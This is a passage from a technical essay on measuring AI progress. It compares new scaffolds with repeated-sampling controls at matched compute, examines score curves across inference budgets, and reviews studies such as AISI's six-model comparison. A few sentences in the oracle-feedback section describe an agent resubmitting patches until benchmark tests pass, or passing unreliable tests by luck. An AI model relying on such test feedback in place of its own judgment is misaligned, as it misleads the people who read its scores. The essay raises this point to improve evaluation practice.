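The simplest way to spend a larger budget is to run the old scaffold several times on each task. Kapoor and colleagues used this as a control in 2024, when they tested three published scaffolds on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The scaffolds debug, search or reflect when their code fails a test. One of the controls, "warming", called a model up to five times until its code passed the example tests, raising the randomness of the output each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best published scaffold. Two of the published scaffolds cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that planning and reflection might still help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench.

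A short calculation shows why this control is hard to beat. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a scaffold has a 30% chance of solving each task, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With a perfect checker to pick out the successful attempt, the old scaffold's score therefore rises from 30% to 76% with no new ideas. A new scaffold that used four times the compute and scored 60% would appear to have doubled performance, but it would score 16 points lower than the old scaffold with four attempts and that checker.

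The 76% figure holds only if every task has the same p. If p is instead 0.6 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, the average is still 30%, but four attempts solve 97% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall. Any spread in difficulty lowers the result, so an evaluator has to run the repeated attempts rather than calculate the control's score from the old scaffold's average.

Brown and colleagues' results show how large the error can be. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in an open scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs, and measured *coverage*, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves. One attempt solved 15.9%. If every task had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would solve 58%, but they solved 29.6%. Even 250 attempts reached only 56%, though that was still well above the 43% of the best single-attempt system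 at the time. Five DeepSeek attempts also solved more tasks than one attempt by a better model in the same scaffold, and cost less. The five attempts cost $10.80 in total, while single attempts solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An evaluator who has run a task N times and seen c successes can estimate coverage for any smaller number of attempts k:

1 − (N − c choose k) ÷ (N choose k)

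This is the chance that a random selection of k runs includes at least one success. With ten runs, three successes and k = 4, it is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. The simpler formula gives 76% when used with the observed rate of 0.3, and its estimates are too low on average.

To test whether anything in the new scaffold besides its prompt helps, the control should also use that prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, did this on 183 tasks in which a model plans a chain of disaster-response tools. With GPT-4o-mini, a scaffold labelled as tree search found a correct plan on 153 tasks, compared with 139 for independent sampling, with nearly equal token use. When independent sampling used the tree search's prompt, it found a correct plan on 154. In this configuration, the scaffold never used earlier plans to guide later ones, so it was effectively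 doing independent sampling too. The original difference was still a scaffolding gain, because the prompt is part of the scaffold, but it didn't come from tree search.

### Choosing one answer

Coverage equals the score only if something reliably identifies the correct attempt. If the system picks one of its k attempts at random, its expected score is the same as for a single attempt.

An imperfect checker falls in between. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer it accepts. With p = 0.3, each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a correct answer and a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) of producing a wrong one that the checker accepts, so 68% of accepted answers (30/44) are correct. Four attempts yield an accepted answer 90% of the time, so the score is 61%, compared with 76% for a perfect checker. More attempts would raise the score toward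 a limit of 68%.

Majority voting needs no checker, but it fails when the correct answer is rare. Brown and colleagues let Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they used majority voting or a reward model to choose an answer, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

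Asking a model to judge the candidates can also reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues gave a verifier the tools' specifications and let it overrule the vote. It corrected 90 of the vote's errors but overturned 175 correct choices.

*Oracle feedback* avoids the problem of selection by telling the system whether its answer is correct. Brown and colleagues' SWE-bench figures depend on it, since they use the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful patch. A programmer repairing the login code doesn't have those tests. An agent that had them could keep producing patches until one passed, without judging for itself when the repair was finished. Unreliable tests make this worse, because every extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues found inconsistent tests in 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks.

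Mirzaei cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that reported gains from self-correction often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. Some jobs do have a reliable checker, such as software that verifies formal proofs, and using it is then a normal part of the work. Either way, the old and new scaffolds need the same feedback, or the comparison will credit the new scaffold with gains that came from the feedback.

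### Repeated sampling against self-criticism

Mirzaei ran the comparison with seven prompting methods, none of which saw the correct answers. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each method answered 150 questions from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and 150 from MATH-500 (competition mathematics). Only four of the methods ran on the 7B model, so there were 36 comparisons.

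The control drew 16 independent answers to each question. From this pool, Mirzaei calculated the accuracy and cost of a majority vote among 1 to 16 answers. That produced a curve, and he compared each method with the point on the curve where voting used the same number of generated tokens. The results for the smallest model on GSM8K include these:

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Vote at equal tokens |
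|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 292 | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Self-Refine (three rounds of criticism and revision) | 1,784 | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| Best of eight, chosen by the model | 2,369 | 71.3% | 79.1% |
| Debate among three copies | 2,539 | 74.0% | 79.2% |

No method was significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was significantly worse, after a correction for testing several methods in each setting. In all ten, the model judged or rewrote its own answers. Two of the ten remained significant after a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons.

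The best-of-eight method allowed a cleaner comparison, because Mirzaei could take the same eight answers and count votes instead of asking the model to choose. Counting votes scored higher by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two tests at 1.5B, and by 5.3 and 17.3 points at 3B. At 7B the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The 7B model mostly agreed with the vote, and when it disagreed it was still wrong more often than right, though there were few such cases.

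One method, Reflexion, did well on the smallest model only because its main step, the retry, never ran. Reflexion retries when the model marks its own answer wrong, and the 1.5B model marked every answer correct. Evaluators of such scaffolds should report how often each optional step runs, along with the score.

The study is better evidence for its method of comparison than for any general conclusion about scaffolds. Qwen2.5 models are old and small by 2026 standards, and larger models may judge their own work better. The methods used no tools, so criticism could draw only on information the model already had, whereas a coding agent gets new information when it reruns its tests. Voting also requires short answers that the system can compare, so it isn't suited to essays or large patches.

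A cap of 1,024 tokens per call also cut off some long solutions, which hurt single answers more than votes. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 MATH-500 questions that every 7B method finished, best-of-eight went from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 points above it. Those were the easier questions, so neither figure is clearly right.

### Larger models and agents with tools

Even with stronger models, scaffolds do not easily beat a control that uses the same amount of compute. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compared SWE-agent with independent single-prompt attempts on Codeforces programming contests. The independent attempts solved more problems at any fixed budget, including with OpenAI's o3, and their lead was largest when the budget was smallest. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five multi-agent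 designs equal numbers of reasoning tokens on questions that require several facts. The single agents matched or beat the multi-agent designs unless the experimenters degraded the model's use of its context.

That exception points to a case where organisation does help. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis, who kept the model fixed, imposed a tight context window and changed only how the scaffold managed the history. The number of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Running the old scaffold more times would do little for a task whose history never fits in the window. But the window limits the tokens in each call, not in the whole run, so a full comparison would also have to match total tokens.

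Production scaffolds often differ more in cost than in score. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode. Changing the scaffold altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one, with a few large exceptions that depended on the model. Costs differed by under 10% in some cases and by three or four times in others. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev tested two models in three open scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Changing the scaffold changed the pass rate by 0 to 8 points and the tokens per solved task by up to 40 times. Changing the model changed the pass rate by 4 to 10 points and the tokens by at most 1.3 times. When the gap is 40 times, the scaffold that uses fewer tokens could make many more attempts for the same money, so comparing single runs probably understates its advantage.

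### A one-instruction change

Rodionov's experiment shows how hard it is to separate a scaffold from the extra compute it uses, even when the scaffolds being compared are almost identical. Both versions used OpenAI's Codex under a small controlling script. In the baseline, Codex had instructions to continue until the task was complete, while in the "stop-and-report" version it had instructions to continue while it could proceed confidently, and to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. The script then resumed the conversation with only a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary.

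Rodionov tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each at two levels of reasoning effort, on three benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual games whose rules the player has to discover, AGI Maze of labyrinths with keys and traps, and Terminal-Bench of practical command-line tasks. Most scores average three runs of the full set. On the 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, the score combines the levels completed with how few actions the agent used, and the cost is in millions of weighted tokens:

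| Model and effort | Baseline score | Baseline cost | Stop-and-report score | Stop-and-report cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 9.4 | 34.9% | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 16.1 | 52.4% | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 16.3 | 77.3% | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 15.3 | 91.0% | 18.0 |

The new instruction also raised the maze score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and increased the cost in all eight. On Terminal-Bench, the score changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points.

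Rodionov offers two explanations and says the experiments can't separate them. Stopping may prompt the agent to reread information it had neglected, or it may simply lead to more reasoning at difficult moments. Token use and success also influence each other, since an agent that reaches later levels keeps playing and uses more tokens.

His figures do allow a rough comparison at equal cost, because raising the reasoning effort also uses more compute. For GPT-5.5, a straight line between the two baseline results gives a score of about 44% at a cost of 14.2 million. Stop-and-report at high effort scored 34.9% for the same cost. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the baseline at maximum effort scored higher and cost less than stop-and-report at extra high effort. A user with compute to spare would therefore have gained more by raising the effort than by adding the instruction. But at extra high effort, the instruction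 added 6.5 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score for only 2% more cost, which is hard to explain by the extra compute alone.

In a further experiment, the script could interrupt the baseline agent at random moments with the same reminder until both versions had used equal compute. If stop-and-report still scored higher, the timing of the stops would be the likely reason.

Small changes to a scaffold can also multiply the compute it uses. Rodionov had the script, instead of the agent, decide when to restart a lost game. The script followed a rule the agent had already been given. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, this change added 11 points to stop-and-report and tripled its cost.

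### When using more compute is the scaffold's purpose

Some engineers would object that a matched budget penalises a scaffold for putting extra compute to use, which is part of its job. A plain agent may stop early or fill its context window, and then cannot use extra budget. Anthropic takes this view of its research system, in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 directs subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic also reports, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many.

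The 80% figure is a correlation, and it does not show that any agent would improve if it used more tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that accuracy on coding tasks often peaked at an intermediate cost. Anthropic is therefore right that turning additional tokens into correct answers is an achievement.

A matched-budget comparison still credits a scaffold for making good use of extra compute, provided the old scaffold is also given a reasonable way to use it. Suppose a single agent scores 40%, and 41% when given four times the budget for repeated attempts and a vote. If a multi-agent scaffold scores 60% with that larger budget, its matched-budget gain is 19 points, out of a total improvement of 20. If repeated attempts had instead brought the single agent to 58%, the matched-budget gain would be only 2 points. Anthropic's comparison with a single agent doesn't show which of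 these cases its system resembles.

### The two gains to report

Let b₀ be the budget the old scaffold normally uses and b₁ the budget of the new one. The gain at matched budget is the scaffolding gain as already defined, with both scaffolds at b₁. The other figure to report is

gain at own budgets = S(m, h₁, b₁) − S(m, h₀, b₀)

which also includes whatever the old scaffold would gain from the extra compute. Retrying and voting are strictly speaking a small addition to h₀, so the evaluator should describe them. The old scaffold may have a better use for the compute, such as a longer run or more reasoning effort, and it should then get the benefit of that. If the new scaffold is the cheaper one, it can have extra attempts until it reaches the old one's budget. Capping the more expensive scaffold instead may cut it off halfway through a task. Scores at several budgets would show whether the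 result depends on the one chosen.

The measured gain from Mirzaei's debate method depends on whether the baseline uses as many tokens. On GSM8K with the smallest model, debate scored 2.0 points more than a single chain of thought but used almost nine times as many tokens. At equal tokens, it scored 5.2 points less than voting, although that difference was not significant after correction. The first comparison is useful for deciding whether to replace a single answer with a debate, but a researcher who wants to know whether debating helps a model reason needs the comparison with voting.

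## Comparing generations across a range of inference budgets

Comparing an old and a new model at the same budget is fair for that budget, but the gap between them may be wider or narrower at another. In its cyber tests, AISI estimated each model's *time horizon*, here the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes 80% of the time. Among the best models released over the previous year, time horizons rose about 60% more steeply with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

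A very small budget can hide almost all of a model's ability. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that scored 0.08% on a mathematics test with a limit of eight tokens per reply and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. At eight tokens, two generations would both score close to zero and look equal. They would also look equal if the budget were large enough for both to solve nearly every task. METR notes that evaluators sometimes keep the budget low to avoid this.

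Reasoning effort is also part of the budget. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, rated models at different effort settings. For six of them, moving from low to high effort added 0.6 to 0.9 logits (units of log-odds), enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to roughly 65 to 71%. That is about as much as the difference between two frontier models, so an old model at high effort could match a new one at low effort.

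### Reading a score curve

A *score curve* gives a system's score at every budget in some range. It is S(m, h, b) with the model m and scaffold h fixed and the budget b varying. In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure what models can do and that evaluators should use score curves instead. In a July 2026 note, METR set out ways to turn a curve into a number, four of which are useful for comparing generations.

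Most evaluators report only the *score at a fixed budget*, which is one point on the curve of score against inference budget. This is enough when the curve levels off at a fairly low budget.

The *score at the plateau* is the height where the curve becomes nearly flat, so a curve that keeps rising has no such score. METR used plateau scores in its original time-horizon study, with token limits high enough for success rates to level off.

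The *expenditure at fixed score* is the smallest budget at which a model reaches a target score. It is finite only if the model can reach the target.

*Returns to expenditure* describe the slope. On many tests, each tenfold increase in budget adds roughly the same number of points:

S(b) ≈ a + c × log₁₀ b

Here c is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in budget. The curve is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic budget axis, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such charts can make progress seem to need less compute than it does. If c is 10, the next 10 points require ten times the original budget, and the 10 after that require a hundred times the original budget. Real agents may do worse than a straight line. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they improved throughout,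 but gained less per tenfold increase at the larger budgets.

METR also describes an expenditure-adjusted score, which runs each model at the budget that maximizes the value of its score minus the cost. This suits a buyer, but it requires setting a price for each point of score.

Two models' curves differ in height and in horizontal position. The vertical gap at any budget is the generational gain as already defined. For the horizontal gap, let B(m, s) be the smallest budget at which model m reaches score s. Then

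horizontal gap at score s = B(m₀, s) ÷ B(m₁, s)

This is how many times the new model's budget the old model needs for the same score.

The invented models from the first section had vertical gaps of 12 points at budget 1 (40% for the old model and 52% for the new) and 14 points at budget 4 (48% and 62%). If the old model kept gaining 8 points each time its budget quadrupled, it would reach 52% at budget 8, compared with budget 1 for the new model, so the horizontal gap at 52% would be a factor of 8. It would reach 62% at a budget of about 45, compared with 4 for the new model, a gap of a factor of about 11. But if the old model levelled off at 50%, it would reach neither score at any budget, and both horizontal gaps would be undefined.

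METR points out that if each new generation simply did the same work for a fixed fraction of the cost, the horizontal gap between two models would be the same at every score and would capture the whole difference between them. METR sees some reason to think that new models instead reach scores that an older model could hardly have reached at any cost.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a horizontal gap from real data, though between models with different amounts of training compute rather than successive releases. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million inference tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by models trained with about 10²⁵. (The paper gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a multiple of about 25, but its token counts imply about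 1.2.) Each point on the paper's curves averages the ten best results at a given level of token use, so the multiple describes groups of models and may not hold for any particular pair.

### AISI's comparison of six models

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured curves for three Claude Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran at high reasoning effort with the same ReAct scaffold, prompts and budgets.

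The tests were Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations, which a judge model grades against doctors' criteria). The agents had tools only on the first three. The budget included input, output and reasoning tokens.

The researchers helped the models use a large budget in three simple ways. They raised the token limit to between 5 and 30 million per run, had the scaffold summarise the history when it passed 130,000 tokens, and let the agent submit up to 999 answers. The scaffold ended the run if a judge model found three consecutive submissions equivalent.

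Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of these runs, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the agent's answer. In the other five, the agent had oracle feedback, and the run ended at the first correct answer. Across 398 tasks and six models, this came to nearly 24,000 runs. On every test except HealthBench, which gives partial credit, a run counted as solved from its first correct submission, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

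McFadyen and colleagues then compared the score at the largest budget with the score at the budget other evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
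| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gains are averages over the six models, and the ranges probably show how much the models differed. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the ranges are almost as large as the gains, so the extra budget must have helped some models far more than others.

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. Terminal-Bench gained only 1.3 points because its typical budget was already close to the largest one, but its score was still rising by about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget. Scores on SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench had nearly levelled off.

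The typical budgets are rough. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no limit on turns. The researchers had to estimate token budgets for two benchmarks from published limits on time or turns, which gave ranges of 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-bench Pro. The table uses the top of each range. An evaluator whose budget was near the bottom would miss much more of the performance gain, since AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two tests by about 25%. The published limit for Humanity's Last Exam counts only output tokens, while the study's curve counts all tokens, so the two aren't quite comparable.

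Feedback hardly affected the gain on FrontierMath, but it nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 to 15.5 points. When people use a model on such questions, there is usually no oracle to provide feedback, so 8.3 points is the more realistic figure.

### Whether the gap widens with the budget

If newer models gain more from each increase in budget, a test with a small budget understates the gain between generations. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose between its first successes and its plateau or the largest budget. They correlated these slopes with release dates using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one and 0 if there is no relation.

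τ was 0.94 for AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, which ten models had attempted in earlier tests. It was 0.60 for FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 for SWE-bench Pro and close to zero for the other two. With six models, a τ of 0.60 means 12 of the 15 pairs were in the expected order, which could still happen by chance. The evidence for a widening gap is strong only for the cyber tasks.

Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent change in slope between release periods on tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, although the budget at which scores peaked generally grew. This agrees with AISI's result for Humanity's Last Exam. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. If newer models are better at using these checks, the gap between generations would widen as the budget grows on coding and cyber tasks, and stay about the same on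 questions answered without tools.

On the short cyber tasks, the curves of all ten models were still rising at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. AISI also has curves for five models on The Last Ones, a long simulated exercise with 32 steps, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Three of these curves were still rising at the end. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5's at a low score and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview's at a high score, though short of all 32 steps. Each model attempted this single exercise five times, so the scores are a weak basis for comparing any two models.

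### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A new model's curve can be higher because it solves tasks the old model never solves, because it solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or because it fails less often on tasks both can solve. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. They call a task unlocked if a model solves it in at least two separate runs. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model has unlocked, *efficiency* is the number of output tokens it needs to solve an unlocked task, and *reliability* is the share of runs in which it solves such a task.

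For each benchmark they fitted a regression of the form

outcome = α + β₁ × date + β₂ × ease + β₃ × date × ease

where *date* runs from the oldest model's release to the newest's on a scale of length 1, and *ease* is the typical success rate of the models on that task. The coefficient β₁ is then the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. For efficiency the outcome was the logarithm of the token count, which the table converts to a percentage:

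| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | −32% (not significant) | +61 |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +7% (not significant) | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | +1 (not significant) |
| SWE-bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach improved significantly on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. The term β₃ tests whether gains were larger on hard tasks. Gains in reach were significantly larger on hard tasks for the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench.

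An old model can make up for lower efficiency with more compute. On the cyber tasks, for example, the newest model used about a quarter of the oldest one's output tokens, so the oldest could match it with roughly four times the output on tasks that both could solve. More compute can also help with low reliability by allowing repeated attempts, if there is a way to recognise a correct one. But when the old model cannot solve a task at any practical budget, more compute cannot replace the new model. Since reach grew on every benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that more compute on an old model often does not replace a newer one.

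AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

### Could the old models have caught up?

The study may exaggerate how many tasks were out of the old models' reach. If an older model solves a task in 10% of runs, it has only a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in ten runs, so the task will usually count as not unlocked. A newer model that solves the same task in 30% of runs has an 85% chance of unlocking it. The regression would treat most of this difference as a gain in reach, even though both models can solve the task and differ only in reliability. With twenty attempts and a perfect checker, the older model would have an 88% chance of solving it.

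Low reliability may be common on hard tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) examined models on a public collection of mathematical programming problems. The chance of success fell exponentially with the time strong human solvers needed, while the number of tokens used per correct answer rose less than proportionally. Low reliability limited these models more than the tokens needed for each success did. An old model could therefore occasionally solve some tasks beyond its measured reach, though an evaluator would need far more than ten runs to find out.

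McFadyen and colleagues mostly had each model use its budget in one long run, which favours new models. When they split the largest budget among ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it, the average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench. On all five main benchmarks, older models tended to gain more from splitting than newer ones, and the three newest models on FrontierMath did worse with a split budget. If each model used its budget in whichever way worked better for it, the measured gain between generations would therefore be smaller, at least where a checker can pick out the correct answer.

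Crediting any correct submission also helps an agent that submits many different answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points with oracle feedback and 9 without it. Older models tended to benefit more from them on this test, so the scoring rule probably narrowed the gap between generations. McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, but their conclusions about longer runs and split budgets stayed the same. The judge model's errors explain little of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, since it accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers when checked against two stronger judges.

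FrontierMath has the largest gains in the table but the weakest data. The study used only 12 public problems, so each one accounts for more than 8 points of reach, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. The other five benchmarks also show gains in reach, but a better scaffold or more attempts could easily offset the 4-point gain on SWE-bench Pro.

The efficiency figures cover only the tasks each model unlocked. Newer models unlock harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, and this could hide some of their savings. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on tasks that every model had unlocked. The saving shrank from 75% to 60% on the cyber tasks and grew from 33% to 39% on Terminal-Bench, so the overall pattern held. Only four FrontierMath tasks qualified, too few for the analysis. The measure counts only output tokens, but the budget also includes input tokens,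 so a 75% saving in output does not mean that the old model needs exactly four times the total budget.

Finally, all the models used the same simple scaffold. A better one might have let the old models solve some of the missing tasks, and it might have helped the new models solve more tasks too. The study measures generational gains in only one scaffold, so it can't show how they would change in another.

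### Choosing the budget range

An evaluator comparing two generations should start at or below the budget others typically use, so the results can be compared with published scores. The top of the range should be the most anyone would realistically spend on a task. For safety tests, this could be far more than an ordinary customer would pay.

An evaluator can first estimate the token budget from the length of the tasks. For each of 289 coding and cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task needed millions of tokens, and the trend implies billions for a week of work. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, so the evaluator should also run a small trial.

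The newest model is the best one for the trial, because an old model's scores can plateau too early to show how far the budget range should extend. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some recent models keep improving well past the largest amount of compute they used on any task in training. Both generations then need to be tested across the full range. Measuring a tenfold horizontal gap requires testing the old model at up to ten times the budget at which the new model reaches the target score.

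If the agent also runs experiments, the budget should include their cost. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and the computers for the experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs, so a curve plotted against tokens alone would have left out most of the cost.

To avoid the cost of running every task separately at every budget, an evaluator can run each attempt only at the largest budget, record when the agent first succeeds, and calculate the scores at smaller budgets from the same runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes this as the most credible kind of budget comparison, because the model, the task and the run are all the same. METR adds the condition that the agent's behaviour must not depend on the budget it expects. For example, an agent with a million tokens might start writing sooner than one with a hundred million. If the scaffold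 tells the agent its budget, the evaluator should check a few points on the curve with separate runs.

### Detecting a false plateau

A curve can be flat because the model has reached its limit, because the scaffold stopped it, or because too few runs were made to see it rise. McFadyen and colleagues tested for a plateau with the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap ÷ 2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2

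They called a curve flat if g was below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs each, a curve exceeds this limit if just two of the 500 runs first succeed during the last doubling. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, one of the 60 runs is enough.

A flat curve in a small sample is also weak evidence of a plateau. If none of n independent runs succeeds in the last doubling of the budget, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate of late successes is about 3/n. For 60 runs that is 5%, or about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. Ruling out a slope of more than 1 point would take about 1,000 runs without a late success, and more if many are repeats of the same tasks. An evaluator should therefore report the slope with a confidence interval and call a curve flat only if the whole interval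 is below the chosen limit.

The next thing to check is why the unsuccessful runs ended. In the AISI runs without feedback, the scaffold stopped between 92 and 100% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks because the agent was repeating its answer. Few agents used their full budget, so those curves may flatten at the right-hand end because the agents had no new ideas or because the scaffold stopped them too soon. Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark where a large share of runs, 34%, used up their tokens. Turn limits, time limits and poor summaries of the history can also flatten a curve. To identify the cause, the evaluator can loosen one of these limits at a time and rerun the unsolved tasks.

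A model that runs out of tokens won't necessarily do better with a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, compared budgets of 2.5 and 5 million tokens on a set of cyber tasks. One model seemed to be short of tokens, but doubling its budget led to almost no more successes, and the testers suspected that it was using its tokens unproductively.

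The most direct test is to give some of the unsolved tasks three to ten times the largest budget. AISI is developing a similar check, in which a budget counts as large enough once further compute no longer extends what a model can do. Such a test needs several runs of each task. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) examined research agents whose best scores stayed flat for long stretches between improvements. The early part of a single run was almost no help in predicting its later gains, but several runs of the same task together gave a useful indication of which tasks had room for improvement. Evaluators can limit the cost with a tool such as the one in AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), which continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable.

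Noise can also make a flat curve appear to rise, because a best-so-far score never falls. In METR's model-training experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR measured their final programs again, they were no faster than the starting point. The gains of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were smaller on remeasurement but still significant. Without the second measurement, METR would have wrongly concluded that the older models improved with more spending, and would have understated the gain between generations.

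If the old model hasn't reached the new one's score at the largest budget tested, the evaluator should report the horizontal gap as a lower bound. For example, if the new model reaches 60% with 1 million tokens and the old one reaches 55% with 10 million, the gap at 60% is more than a factor of 10. The gap is undefined only if the old model's curve levels off below 60%.

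## Converting both gains into a common unit

A score curve gives a gain either as points at a fixed budget or as a multiple of the budget at a fixed score. Neither figure can be compared across tests. Seven points on school arithmetic is a different amount of improvement from seven points on research mathematics, so an analyst can't simply divide a scaffolding gain on one test by a generational gain on the other. Converting both gains to a common unit, such as training compute or months of progress, is meant to solve this.

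Within a single experiment, converting both gains into a common unit often leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose a scaffold adds 7 points and a new model adds 14 on the same tasks. If models gain one point a month, the gains equal 7 and 14 months of progress, and the ratio is still 0.5. The ratio changes only if a point converts to more of the new unit in some parts of the scale than in others, or if the analyst converts the two gains at different rates.

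### Percentage points and log-odds

Percentage points are easy to understand, since a gain of 5 points on a 200-task test means 10 more tasks solved, but equal gains in points may not be equal improvements. Epoch AI used raw points to compare the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one before it, and conceded that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%. Going from 90% to 95% halves the failures, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them.

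The usual remedy is the *logit*, or log-odds, of a score p:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, or the number of successes per failure. A score of 50% has odds of 1, and a score of 90% has odds of 9. A gain in logits measures how much the odds have multiplied:

| Change in score | Gain in points | Odds multiply by | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
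| 50% to 60% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 2.1 | 0.75 |

If a scaffold raises an old model's score from 50% to 60% and a new model's from 90% to 95%, the new model's gain is half as large in percentage points but nearly twice as large in logits. Anyone who claims that scaffolds help newer models less therefore has to specify the unit.

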